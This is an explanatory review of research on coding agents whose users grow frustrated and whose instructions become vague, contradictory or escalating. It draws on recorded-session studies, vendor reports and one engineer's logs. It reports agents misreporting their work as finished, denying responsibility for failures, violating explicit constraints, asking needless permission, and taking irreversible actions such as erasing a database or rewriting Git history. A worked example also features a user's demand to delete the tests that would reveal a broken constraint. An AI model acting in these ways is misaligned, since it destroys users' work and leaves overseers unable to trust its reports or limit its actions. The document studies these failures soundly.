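# How coding agents should respond when a frustrated user's instructions degrade during a session

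## Coding agent sessions and how instructions degrade

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read and edit files and run commands in a software project. A developer types an instruction, the agent carries it out, and the developer looks at the result and types again. A session is one continuous exchange of this kind. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work this way.

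When a coding session goes wrong, the developer's messages sometimes become a worse guide to what the developer wants. The messages may get vaguer, contradict earlier instructions, or demand something drastic. Almost no studies have directly tested how an agent should respond, so most of the evidence comes from research on related questions.

### What happens in one turn

A turn is one user message plus everything the agent does and says before the next one. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the work inside a turn as a loop of gathering context, acting and checking the result. If the developer asks the agent to fix failing tests, it might run the tests, read the errors, search for the source files involved, edit them and run the tests again. Each step is a tool call, and each call returns text that shapes the next one. A single message can set off dozens of calls. The agent reports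 what it did at the end of the turn, but the developer can interrupt the agent partway through to stop it or add a correction.

A model's context is everything it can see when it acts: the conversation so far, the contents of files, the output of commands (including failed attempts) and any standing instructions that the developer keeps in a project file. As a session nears the context's size limit, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed early instructions may be lost. A developer can therefore believe that a rule from the first message still holds when the agent can no longer see it. Rules in the main project file are safer, because Claude Code rereads that file from disk after each summary.

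Permissions determine which actions a coding agent can take on its own and which need approval. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two layers of control in Codex, a sandbox that limits what the agent can access and an approval policy that sets when it must stop and ask. In the standard preset, Codex edits files and runs commands freely inside the project folder but asks before editing files elsewhere or using the network. Claude Code's Manual mode stops for approval before most edits and commands. In its auto mode, now the usual starting mode, a second model called the classifier reviews actions in the developer's place, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*.

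*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) explains the change by noting that users approve 97% of permission prompts, though they reject 39% of the agent's plans. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were working in a mock project. Still, the decline suggests that an approval means least late in a long session, when instructions have also had time to degrade.

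Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, so the developer can easily undo a mistaken edit. The snapshots do not cover databases, deployments or other remote systems. Actions that nobody can easily undo, such as deleting live data, are irreversible.

### Three kinds of degraded instruction

A degraded instruction guides the agent less well than earlier ones did. It may be vaguer, leaving out information the agent needs to choose well. It may be contradictory, conflicting with an earlier message without making clear which one now applies. Or it may be escalating, with the user demanding riskier or more drastic action, or removing a safeguard, because earlier attempts failed.

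Instructions have degraded if they guide the agent less well than the same user's earlier messages did. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of recorded coding sessions, labels each session by the user's behaviour, and the labels include "vague requester" and "mind changer". A user who is vague from the start is a vague requester, but their instructions haven't degraded. Nor have those of a user who writes "forget page numbers, scrolling is fine after all", because the message tells the agent what has changed.

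The developer in this invented session runs a web shop with a staff page that shows every order in one very long list. Pagination means splitting such a list into pages. The API defines how the staff page, and any other program, requests data from the server.

| | Message | How it degrades | What the developer still wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Add pagination to the orders page. Don't change the API." | It doesn't, though "pagination" leaves the form open | Orders in pages, API untouched |
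| 2 | "No. Page numbers." | It doesn't: it is curt, but it settles the open point | Numbered pages, API untouched |
| 3 | "Still broken. Just fix it." | Vaguer: no symptom and no place to look | Page numbers that work |
| 4 | "Make the server send 20 at a time." | Contradicts message 1 without withdrawing it | Twenty orders per page, and possibly still an unchanged API |
| 5 | "Stop asking. Delete the failing tests and push to main." | Escalates: removes a safeguard and publishes the result | The finished feature, and fewer interruptions |

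After message 1, the agent builds infinite scroll, where more orders load as the reader scrolls. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports this misreading as an example from its study of 20,574 real sessions. After message 2, the agent adds page numbers, but clicking them does nothing. After message 3, it guesses wrong about the fault. After message 4, it changes the server, the API tests start to fail, and the agent asks what to do about them.

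Message 4 is the hardest to interpret. The developer may have dropped the rule about the API, or may have forgotten it while thinking about the list. If they forgot it, the change does real damage, because a phone app that expects every order would start receiving only twenty. An optional page setting would leave old requests working, but only the developer can say whether adding one counts as changing the API. Contradictions like this one seem to be an uncommon source of trouble. Tang and colleagues started with a separate category for breakdowns caused by inconsistent instructions, found it in 0.11% of cases, and merged it into underspecified instructions. However, they counted only breakdowns that the developer visibly objected to, so their figure leaves out contradictions that the agent resolved badly without anyone noticing.

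Message 5 contains two dangerous requests, to delete the failing tests and to push to main. Those tests are the ones that would reveal a changed API, so deleting them destroys the evidence that the agent broke the constraint (an explicit limit set by the user) in message 1. Pushing to main uploads the work to the branch that colleagues build on. A later commit can reverse an ordinary push, but by then others may have copied the code, or an automatic release may have gone out.

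Permissions would catch only some of this. A push needs the network, so Codex in its standard preset would stop for approval. Claude Code's auto mode blocks forced pushes, which overwrite shared history, and pushes with certain dangerous contents, such as secrets. But it lets the agent push to main by default, so an ordinary push of the orders page would normally go through. Anthropic's list of blocked actions protects tests from deletion only where they guard security. Most edits inside the project folder skip the classifier, so compliance with "Don't change the API" depends on the agent's own judgement while it edits the server code.

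### Four responses

The agent has four basic options. It can comply, or it can ask a clarifying question before acting if the instruction leaves something important open. It can also restate the goal as it understands it, so that the developer can spot a mistake, or propose another approach to the same goal.

The agent can combine these options. In three sentences, a reply to message 4 could remind the developer that the aim was page numbers with the API unchanged, point out that the browser can split the full list into pages of twenty without any change to the server, and ask which the developer prefers. This uses every option except compliance. For message 5, the agent could comply in part by saving the work to a separate branch, leaving the tests alone and giving the reason in one line. The agent can also investigate before asking a question. After message 3, it could open the page and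 click "2", which would probably reveal the fault and make a question unnecessary.

Each option can be done badly. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a taxonomy of failures in delegating work to agents, includes "over-escalation". In one account, an agent kept announcing a plan for a small piece of restructuring and produced another version of it every time the user pressed "continue". In another, a user expressed general annoyance about the pace of work, and the agent spent several messages apologizing and thanking the user for their patience without ever asking what would help. The first agent looked like it was restating the goal and the second looked attentive, but neither moved the work along.

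According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. That suits the developer who writes "Stop asking", but it makes the agent more likely to guess wrong about message 4.

### Giving in, and objecting too much

User pushback is a user message that corrects or rejects the agent's work or reports that it failed, such as "No. Page numbers." or "Still broken." Baumann and colleagues found it in 45.7% of turns. An agent objection is when the agent tells the user that an instruction seems mistaken or harmful, whether or not it then complies. For example, if the agent warns about the phone app and then changes the server anyway in the same turn, it has both objected and complied.

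Sycophancy means going along with a user's view or wish at the expense of accuracy or the user's own goal, such as deleting the tests because the developer sounds angry. The opposite error is objecting when the user is right, such as defending infinite scroll after message 2. According to *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built on simulated conversations, a model should change a well-supported position in response to new facts or arguments, but not in response to insistence or distress alone. Reducing one error can increase the other. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) measured how often models adopted a suggested answer to multiple-choice questions. When the user made the suggestion, Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the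 figures were 27% and 98%. Half the suggestions were correct, so Opus 5, the less sycophantic model, also rejected more correct answers.

These definitions suit factual claims better than coding sessions, where most messages express wishes. A developer can't be wrong about wanting page numbers, so insisting on them is reason enough for the agent to add them. Pulipaka and colleagues allow for this with a separate rule that leaves personal decisions to the user. The rule permits firm advice but not making further help depend on the user taking it. Insistence should therefore count for a good deal when the developer is choosing a layout, but for much less as evidence that the tests are wrong.

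An agent can acknowledge that a user is frustrated without giving in. Pulipaka and colleagues score the two separately, and a brief acknowledgement passes. They warn that evaluations which treat any warmth as weakness push models into a "paternalism trap", where the reply is factually correct but reads as cold or dismissive.

### Why frustration is hard to read

Frustration among programmers predates coding agents. When Ford and Parnin asked 45 developers about it in 2015, 67% called it a severe issue for them, according to *Towards a Theory of Affect and Software Developers' Performance* (2016). In *Emotional Strain and Frustration in LLM Interactions in Software Engineering* (2025), Martinez Montes and Khojah surveyed 62 software engineers about frustration with language models. A common trigger was the model repeating a wrong answer after several corrections, and two respondents named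 its constant apologies. Of the 62, 41 said they reworded the prompt and tried again when they got an unexpected answer.

The survey relied on what people recalled about their own habits, mostly with chatbots. It does show that frustration doesn't always degrade an instruction. One engineer wanted a model to fill a single cell in a notebook, but it kept returning code for two. Annoyed, the engineer gave a more precise instruction, spelling out what to do and what not to do, as if to a child.

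A short message doesn't prove frustration either. "No. Page numbers." could come from someone who is angry, someone late for a meeting, or someone who always types like that. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for training coding agents, labels a user's lone "OK" or "Hmm" as neutral, or as positive if the user immediately builds on the result. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) treats emphatic capitals, repetition and increasing negation as typical of frustrated messages to ChatGPT, but one of its examples is a plain "thats still wrong", which a calm person could easily have written. In *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!* (2024), three experts reached only moderate agreement on whether users of an automated booking and reception system were frustrated.

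The most direct evidence on very short messages comes from telephone calls. In *Does the Voice Matter?*, Michael, Ellis and colleagues (2026) studied patients talking to an automated clinical caller. Annotators who could hear the calls marked the answer "Some of the time" as frustrated in one call and not frustrated in another. Five language models given only transcripts each identified just 3 or 4 of the 39 one-word answers that the annotators had marked as frustrated. The difference was in the voice, which a typed message lacks. But the models saw each answer in isolation, whereas a coding agent usually has the earlier messages and its own failed attempts in context, which ought to help.

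One detector already running in a coding agent is much cruder. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally leaked code from Claude Code that appears to scan prompts for profanity, insults and phrases such as "this sucks", according to Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic's Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*. Alex Kim, a developer who analysed the leak, said the signal only tracks how users fare from release to release and does not change the model's replies. Such a filter would probably flag none of the five messages about the orders page, even the last.

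## What recorded sessions show about user pushback

Frustration is hard to read from text, and researchers who study recorded sessions have mostly counted user pushback instead. "Still broken" is pushback whether or not the user is upset, and two people reading the same transcript will usually agree about it. Counts of pushback give some idea of what usually prompts a complaint and how often the agent's own work is to blame, but they can't establish how an agent should respond to a degraded instruction.

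### How often users push back

Baumann and colleagues built their collection from sessions that developers had chosen to publish. The developers use a tool called Entire, which saves each exchange with a coding agent alongside the resulting code, and they opt in to pushing these records to public branches on GitHub. By 4 September 2026, the collection held about 18,000 sessions from 707 projects, with 230,000 user messages and 2 million tool calls, according to the SWE-chat project's website, *Coding Agent Interactions From Real Users in the Wild* (2026). The sessions come from 589 people, an average of about 30 each.

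A language model labelled each user message after reading the session up to that point. Three kinds of message count as pushback. In a correction, the user supplies missing information or changes direction ("you changed the wrong file"). In a rejection, the user refuses the work without offering a fix ("undo that"). In a failure report, the user says that something doesn't work ("same error, try again"). In the orders-page session, message 2 would be a correction and message 3 a failure report. Interruptions are counted separately.

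Baumann and colleagues first released the collection in April 2026, with about 6,000 sessions. The figures for Claude Code have risen since then:

| Share of Claude Code turns | April 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| User pushes back | 39% | 45.7% |
| User interrupts the agent | 3.3% to 6.0%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote | 4.5% |
| User does either | about 44% | 50.2% |
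| Agent asks a clarifying question | 1.4% | 3.4% |

When Baumann and colleagues plotted the revised figures over time, the rates stayed fairly level from January to September. A different mix of projects, or some difference in the labelling, would explain the rise better than users losing patience over the summer.

The 45.7% is also much less exact than it looks. Two people independently labelled 90 messages as pushback or not, and agreed on 94% of them. Baumann and colleagues labelled the whole collection with a small model, chosen partly for its low cost, which matched the agreed human labels on only 79% of 100 messages. If all the model's errors ran in one direction, the true rate could be as low as 25% or as high as 67%. The errors probably cancel to some extent, but Baumann and colleagues warn against taking the labels at face value.

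Their definition is also broad. The labelling instructions list "on second thought, skip the tests" as a correction, although the agent may have done nothing wrong. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a project that simulates users from recorded sessions, uses a narrower definition. It counts a change of direction only if the agent's work prompted it, and it doesn't count information that the agent couldn't have had. An angry tone isn't enough either, because the labeller has to judge the content of the message against the agent's latest work.

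### Users who know what they want

The most common user type that Baumann and colleagues assigned to sessions, at 39.2%, is the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal throughout and makes exact corrections to the way the agent carries it out. In one example from SWE-chat, the user asks for a short random identifier in a name, then tells the agent not to create a separate function for it, then asks for a different default name. The messages are curt and at least one is plainly pushback, but the instructions aren't degrading, because each one tells the agent exactly what to change.

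The other main types are the vague requester and the mind changer, such as a user who first wanted to hide a command and then decided to remove it.

These types are of limited help with degraded instructions because each session gets a single label for its dominant pattern. A developer who makes four exact corrections and then writes "just fix it" is still labeled an expert nitpicker. The model's labels matched the human ones for 69% of the sessions checked. The types seem to partly reflect users' habits. On average, a user's most frequent label fits 74.5% of that user's sessions, though users with only one session match automatically, which raises the average.

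A session can fail even when the user gives exact instructions. In another example from SWE-chat, a user complained that the blocks in a history list appeared too slowly. The agent adjusted the delay between individual blocks. The user replied that this was the wrong parameter and that the surrounding container's animation was the slow part. The agent kept changing the wrong setting, and the session ended with nothing committed. The user had already named the faulty part, so a clarifying question would have added little. The agent needed to check which setting controlled that animation.

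Work on the visible parts of an application drew the most pushback in the April data, at 75%. That may be because an agent can run tests on server code but often can't tell whether a page looks right. Work on the orders page falls into this category.

### The sessions that nobody published

The worst sessions are mostly missing from the collection. If a developer throws away everything the agent did, the record never reaches GitHub. Baumann and colleagues wrote in April that users rarely abandon a session, but their data would look much the same if users abandoned sessions often.

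Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. It looks separately at troubled sessions, those in which a model found strong evidence of errors, failed tests, repeated attempts or a frustrated user. Users whom the model rated as novices at the task abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions, meaning the session failed and produced no code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Novices reached at least partial success in 60% of troubled sessions, and users of intermediate skill or better did so in about 80%.

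Most troubled sessions make some progress, and people who understand the task recover more often. The second result may partly reflect how Anthropic measured expertise. One signal was whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the user, so catching the agent's mistakes made a user look more expert. Even so, pushback can come from a user who sees the problem more clearly than the agent does.

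### How often agents ask

In Baumann and colleagues' data, the agent asks clarifying questions less often than users interrupt it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found the opposite in 500,000 Claude Code sessions. New users interrupted in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, so the agent probably asked questions in more than 5% of turns, compared with 1.4% and then 3.4% in Baumann and colleagues' data. They called the difference surprising and did not explain it.

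The likeliest reason is that the two teams counted different things. The example that Baumann and colleagues give of a clarifying question is a call to AskUserQuestion, a Claude Code tool that pauses the work and offers the user a set of options. If they counted only those calls, they missed every question that the agent typed at the end of an ordinary reply. Anthropic had Claude read the pauses and sort them by reason, which takes in much more:

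| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or a correction | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to carry on alone | 7% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
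| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The users also differ. Anthropic sampled Claude Code users in general during late 2025 and early 2026, while the published sessions come from a few hundred open-source developers and run to September. Anthropic says features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent proposes a plan before editing anything, may affect how often Claude asks questions.

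Only 13% of the stops dealt with a vague or incomplete request, the kind of stop that would help most after "Just fix it". How often agents ask does seem to depend on the task. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In Baumann and colleagues' revised data, agents asked in 6.8% of turns when the user wanted code written and in 2.7% when the user wanted something explained or tested. Neither team reported whether agents ask more after the user pushes back, or checked whether the questions were worth asking. Anthropic concedes that some may have been unnecessary.

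Interruptions are a poor sign of frustration. Only 17% of them happened because the agent was slow or stuck, which would annoy most people, and in another 14% the user had enough help or wanted to take over. Experienced users interrupt more often, but they also let the agent run without approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users. Anthropic takes this to mean that experienced users have stopped checking each step and watch for mistakes instead.

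In the April data, the agent's last action before an interruption was most often leaving Plan Mode (32% of interruptions). Users had just read what the agent intended to do, and stopped it before it changed any code. This is weak evidence for restating the goal, because it suggests that users act on a statement of what the agent is about to do.

### How Tang and colleagues found breakdowns

Tang and colleagues studied breakdowns between developer and agent, which they call misalignment. Of their 20,574 sessions, 14,789 come from SpecStory, a tool that saves chat histories as files in the developer's project. The other 5,785, more than a quarter, come from an early version of Baumann and colleagues' collection. Because the two studies share these sessions, agreement between them isn't independent confirmation.

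GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole, because a complaint in turn 8 may only make sense next to an instruction in turn 3. For every breakdown, it wrote a short record of what the developer wanted, what the agent did, how the developer objected and what harm resulted, with quotations and turn numbers as evidence. In a second pass, it checked whether the quotations supported each claim, and only 16,118 of the 29,896 records passed.

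The rejected records show that a model readily finds fault when asked to. More than a third of them were claims that the agent had failed to do something it might have done outside the visible log. About a fifth were claims that the agent had misread the developer's intention, although the developer never objected. Two experts reviewed 200 of the surviving records and judged 93% of them genuine. They also read 30 full sessions to see what the process had missed, and rated its coverage 1.77 out of 2 on average.

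Tang and colleagues found 0.051 breakdowns per user turn in command-line agents such as Claude Code, or about one in every twenty turns, and 0.132 in agents built into a code editor. Both rates are far lower than the 45.7% of turns in which Baumann and colleagues found pushback. One breakdown can draw several complaints, and many of the messages that Baumann and colleagues count as pushback steer the agent without objecting to anything serious, so 45.7% is not the share of turns in which the agent fails.

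### Most breakdowns follow a clear instruction

Tang and colleagues sorted the breakdowns into seven forms. A breakdown can take more than one form, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Form | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Violating a constraint | 38.33% | Expanding a minimal change to one database column into a full migration |
| Misreading intent | 26.95% | Building infinite scroll when the developer wanted page numbers |
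| Misreporting its own work | 22.58% | Calling a feature complete just before it fails on a missing database column |
| Faulty implementation | 17.82% | Adding a test that expects the wrong year |
| Wrong diagnosis | 11.56% | Blaming outdated build settings for errors in the project's own files |
| Overreach | 10.20% | Changing a slide's layout when the developer only asked why it looked that way |
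| Malformed command | 2.87% | Using Bash syntax in PowerShell, which rejects it |

Many of the violated constraints concern how the agent works, and developers often had to repeat them. Some agents kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them to stop. Others marked tasks as done even though the developer had asked to approve them first. By this standard, "Stop asking" in message 5 is a constraint, and an agent that answers it with another question has violated it. The agent therefore has more reason to avoid asking, though the instruction doesn't justify deleting the tests.

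The most common cause of breakdowns was "instruction-following failure", at 36.49%. Another 26.85% had no clear cause in the log, and 15.36% came from an underspecified instruction. In 11.11%, the agent acted before looking at the project closely enough, and in 4.30% it lost track of something from earlier in the conversation.

Tang and colleagues use the top category when the instruction was clear, the agent didn't follow it and nothing in the log shows why. They give it as the cause of 73.68% of constraint violations, but it explains less than its name suggests, because it mostly restates that the agent broke the constraint. It does indicate that the developer's wording wasn't visibly at fault. When agents misread intent, by contrast, an underspecified instruction was a cause 44.10% of the time, so the developer had often left a gap that the agent filled wrongly.

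The model's cause labels matched the experts' agreed labels in 72% of cases. The two experts had matched each other in only 65% before they discussed their differences. Clear instructions outnumber underspecified ones by more than two to one, so the order of the shares is probably right despite the labeling errors, but the exact figures aren't very reliable.

A bigger problem is that the study was likely to find the agent at fault, because its extraction prompt targets cases where the agent departed from what the developer said or meant. The study therefore doesn't record cases where a developer gave a muddled instruction and the agent happened to guess right, or where a developer asked for something harmful and was content with the result.

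Even so, the figures are relevant to message 3 in the orders-page session. When a developer writes "Still broken. Just fix it.", the agent should first suspect its own work, because developers rarely send such a message when the job was done properly. It should also distrust its own earlier reports, since false claims of this kind figure in more than a fifth of all breakdowns. If the agent wrote "Page numbers now work" in the previous turn, that sentence is still in its context, but clicking "2" is better evidence of whether they work.

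Between February 2025 and April 2026, breakdowns per turn became less common. Faulty code and wrong diagnoses made up a shrinking share of them, while the share from constraint violations and misreporting grew. Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards working code more than keeping to the user's limits or reporting honestly, because tests can measure the code. Their data ends in April 2026, and newer models may have changed the balance again.

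### What breakdowns cost and who repairs them

In 90.50% of breakdowns, the developer lost only time, effort or trust. Another 8.44% caused damage that was easy to reverse, such as a broken build. Eleven, or 0.07%, caused damage that was hard to reverse, and five of those affected live services or other systems outside the developer's project. In most of the 11, the agent crossed an explicit limit on what it was allowed to do. One agent finalized a release without confirmation, and another rewrote the project's Git history and deleted the developer's uncommitted work.

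The number 11 is less certain than the general picture. Severity was the hardest thing for the model to label, and its labels matched the experts' in only 64% of cases. When Tang and colleagues reran 500 sessions with Claude Opus 4.8, the share of damage that was hard to reverse stayed below 2%. That is reassuring, but a rate just under 2% would mean about 300 such episodes in the full data. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls agents make through its API are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That figure includes the many actions that go well. Still, it suggests that a modest number of risky actions is enough to do lasting harm at scale, and that saving the most caution for those actions would have little downside.

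Only 1,504 of the breakdowns (9.33%) reached a visible resolution in the conversation. The agent fixed 91.49% of these after user pushback and 2.99% without being told, and the developer took over in the remaining 5.52%.

These numbers can't establish that agents rarely notice their own mistakes, because a breakdown enters the data only if the developer objected to something. If an agent tests its page numbers, finds that they do nothing and fixes them before the turn ends, the developer has nothing to object to and no breakdown is recorded. The numbers also can't establish how well pushback works. People report failures more readily than they confirm successes, so many of the other 14,614 breakdowns may have ended well without the developer saying so.

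For malformed commands, the agent corrected itself in 20.21% of the resolved cases, far above the average. A command that fails prints an error immediately, so the agent learns of the mistake without the user's help. Running the code after each change gives an agent the same kind of warning about other mistakes, so the user doesn't have to point them out.

### From one session to the next

Breakdowns tend to recur within a project. When a session contained at least one, the next session in that project had one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without any. The same kinds of breakdown also tended to recur. This tendency was strongest for malformed commands, which were about four times as likely as usual if the previous session had included one.

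The figures fit the explanation that bad sessions irritate users, who then write worse instructions the next day, but they also fit one in which nothing carries over. Suppose half of all sessions belong to difficult projects, where 62% of sessions have a breakdown, and half to easy ones, where 20% do, and that sessions within a project are independent of each other. A breakdown then makes it more likely that the project is difficult, so the probability of a breakdown in the next session is about 0.52 after a session with one and 0.34 after a session without, almost exactly what Tang and colleagues observed. The same forms of breakdown also recur, which suggests a cause other than the user's mood. An agent that uses Bash syntax in PowerShell today will probably do so tomorrow, whatever mood the developer is in, unless someone writes the rule down where the agent will see it.

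If frustration does carry over, the agent will have trouble noticing, because a new session normally starts without the previous conversation in its context. A user who remembers yesterday's three failed attempts might begin with "Do it properly this time", which refers to work the agent can't see. Checking the project's recent history or asking what went wrong would help more than guessing.

### Anger, and change within a session

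Neither team measured frustration. Tang and colleagues left the profanity in their quotations because they regard a complaint's intensity as a sign of how serious the breakdown was, but they never scored that intensity. One of their examples shows why treating an angry message as a degraded instruction would be a mistake.

The developer wanted to let people log in without passwords. The agent changed the settings for the user account database in Terraform, a tool that builds cloud systems from configuration files. Terraform replaced the database, which erased the existing user data. The developer responded with capitals and insults. The agent then proposed further changes that would have deleted the new database too. The developer swore again and explained that this was what the error message meant. After reverting the code and starting to recover the system by hand, the developer told the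 agent to stop implementing and only plan a safe recovery.

This user was as angry as anyone in the published examples, yet the user's instructions improved. The user identified the damage, explained the error and finally took a dangerous power away from the agent. An agent that only tried to soothe the user would have missed the most important technical information in the session. Tang and colleagues chose this single case to illustrate constraint violations, so it can't show how often angry users' instructions improve.

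The two studies also don't show whether instructions get worse as a session goes on. Baumann and colleagues track pushback by calendar date, and the only order they examine is that of the agent's tool calls within a turn. Tang and colleagues note which forms of breakdown appear together in a session but don't analyze their order. Both collections keep the turns in order, so either could be used to compare early and late messages.

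*UserSWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, uses 20,859 sessions with a commercial coding assistant to measure how users' phrasing of requests changes from one turn to the next. In 53% of the 13,530 sessions that changed code, the user began by describing a clear symptom without suggesting a cause. The benchmark uses the measured changes to script its simulated users, so every agent tested on a task faces the same shifts in how the user writes.

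## How one developer's language changed in Claude Code sessions

Ben Vanik's *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026) is the closest record of how one person's wording changes while an agent's work gets worse, which the large collections don't track. Vanik, a compiler engineer, had Claude analyse his own Claude Code logs from early 2026. The report compares changes in the agent's behaviour with changes in the words he typed. It covers a single user, and its purpose was to persuade Anthropic that the product had got worse.

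### One set of logs, published twice

Most people learned of these figures from a complaint that Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, filed on Claude Code's GitHub page in April 2026. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* quotes Laurenzo as writing that Claude could no longer "be trusted to perform complex engineering", and notes that Claude generated the report attached to the complaint.

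The unsigned vibecodehq article *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* says that Laurenzo and Vanik work together on IREE, an open-source AI compiler. The figures it quotes from Laurenzo's complaint match Vanik's exactly, so the two reports are one analysis and their agreement doesn't corroborate the findings. The logs seem to be Vanik's, since the analysis describes a single user and ends with thanks to "Ben" for building the tools behind it.

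The analysis draws on 6,852 session files from four projects, dated 30 January to 1 April 2026, and more than 18,000 user prompts. Claude split the data at 8 March, when users began reporting worse results and Claude Code had just started hiding more than half of the model's thinking, the reasoning text it produces before acting. The word counts use only 11,323 of the prompts. Most of the others probably date from January, for which Vanik had only summaries because Claude had deleted the logs.

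### The agent changed first

| | 30 Jan–12 Feb | 13 Feb–7 Mar | 8–23 Mar | 24 Mar–1 Apr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 to 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent hadn't recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% | not given |
| Visible reversals, such as "no wait", per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 | 26.6 |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 11.4 |

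An agent that edits a file without reading it can easily break the code around the edit. For example, it might add page numbers to the orders page without opening the file that loads the orders.

Most of the fall in reading came well before 8 March. The weekly figure was already down to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, and fell only from 2.5 to 2.2 across the 8 March split. Interruptions rose mainly after the split. This order fits a user reacting to worse work better than a bad-tempered user causing it, though one person's logs can't rule out that both happened.

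The baseline is not very reliable. If 72 unread edits made up 6.2% of the first fortnight's total, the agent made only about 1,160 edits in that time, compared with about 14,900 between 8 and 23 March. The agent read 21.8 files per edit in the first week of logs and 6.3 a week later, so the ratio depends heavily on what the agent is working on.

### What happened to the user's words

The counts in brackets below, and the average prompt length, follow from the rates and totals that Vanik published.

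| | Before 8 March | From 8 March |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with a frustration marker | 5.8% | 9.8% |
| Positive words for each negative word | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| "Great" per 1,000 words | 3.00 | 1.57 |
| "Please" per 1,000 words | 0.25 (about 80 uses) | 0.13 (about 26) |
| "Thanks" per 1,000 words | 0.04 (about 14 uses) | 0.02 (about 4) |
| "Simplest" per 1,000 words | 0.01 (about 4 uses) | 0.09 (about 19) |
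| "Read" per 1,000 words | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| "Commit" per 1,000 words | 2.84 | 1.21 |
| Average words per prompt | 43 | 51 |

The analysis calls this a collapse in sentiment and politeness, which is too strong. "Please" fell by 49%, but Vanik had used it only about once every 90 prompts when things were going well. The 642% rise in "simplest" amounts to 15 extra uses, and Vanik may have been quoting the agent, which had also been using the word more often. Negative words rose by about a fifth, from 1.8 to 2.2 per 1,000, but they include "wrong", "broken" and "bad", which a calm person also needs to report a bug. "Great" often opened the next instruction, as in "great, let's...", so its decline may reflect fewer finished steps rather than less warmth.

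The share of prompts with a frustration marker is the most direct measure, but the analysis doesn't define what counts as one. At face value, the share rose substantially, but about nine in ten prompts after 8 March still contained no marker.

The limited evidence suggests that Vanik's instructions did not also get worse, though Claude only counted words and did not rate the prompts for clarity. The prompts got longer. "Read" became more common, apparently because Vanik kept telling the agent to read the file first, which is a very precise correction. "Commit" fell by 58%, and according to the analysis, Vanik stopped trusting the agent with commits. Vanik seems to have taken a risky job away from the agent rather than giving it riskier ones, as an escalating user would have done.

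None of these clues is strong, because pasted error messages would also make prompts longer, and a developer with less working code has less to commit. Still, an agent that treated Vanik's harsher wording as a sign of confused instructions would probably have made things worse.

### The stop hook

A hook is a script that Claude Code runs at a set point in its work. Vanik's stop hook runs whenever the agent tries to end its turn. It searches the agent's last message for about 50 phrases. At the first match, it blocks the agent from stopping and sends back a correction as the next instruction. If the agent wrote "should I continue", the correction begins "Do not ask." The hook fires only once per turn to avoid an endless loop.

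According to the analysis, the hook fired 173 times in 17 days:

| What the agent did | Times caught | Typical phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Denied responsibility for a failure | 73 | "not caused by my changes" |
| Asked permission to carry on | 40 | "should I continue?" |
| Stopped early | 18 | "good stopping point" |
| Wrote a fault off as a known limitation | 14 | "future work" |
| Blamed the length of the session | 4 | "continue in a new session" |

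The categories add up to 149 and the daily counts to 176, so the figures are approximate.

The 40 requests for permission are decent evidence that needless questions can frustrate a user. Vanik wanted the agent to work for 30 minutes or more without him, and each "should I continue?" would have left it idle until he typed the obvious answer. He disliked this enough to automate the answer. But Claude didn't check whether Vanik's next message after such a question was angrier than usual, so it's unclear how much of his frustration came from the questions and how much from the bad code. The agent also denied responsibility nearly twice as often as it asked for permission, and this is labeled "the #1 problem" in a comment in the script.

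Unlike the answer to a clarifying question, the answer to one of these requests wouldn't change what the agent does. If the agent responds to message 4 in the orders-page session with "Should the phone app still receive every order?", none of the hook's phrases match, and the agent can stop and wait for a reply. But if it writes "This will delete the live orders table. Shall I proceed?", the hook matches "shall I proceed" and returns "Do not ask. Proceed." Claude Code's permission system might still block the deletion, but the hook would have overridden the agent's caution when a question was most worth asking.

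The hook also fires on harmless sentences. For example, "The orders list was getting long, so I split it into pages" contains "getting long", so it would trigger a reminder to the agent that sessions are unlimited. Some of the 173 firings may be false positives like this.

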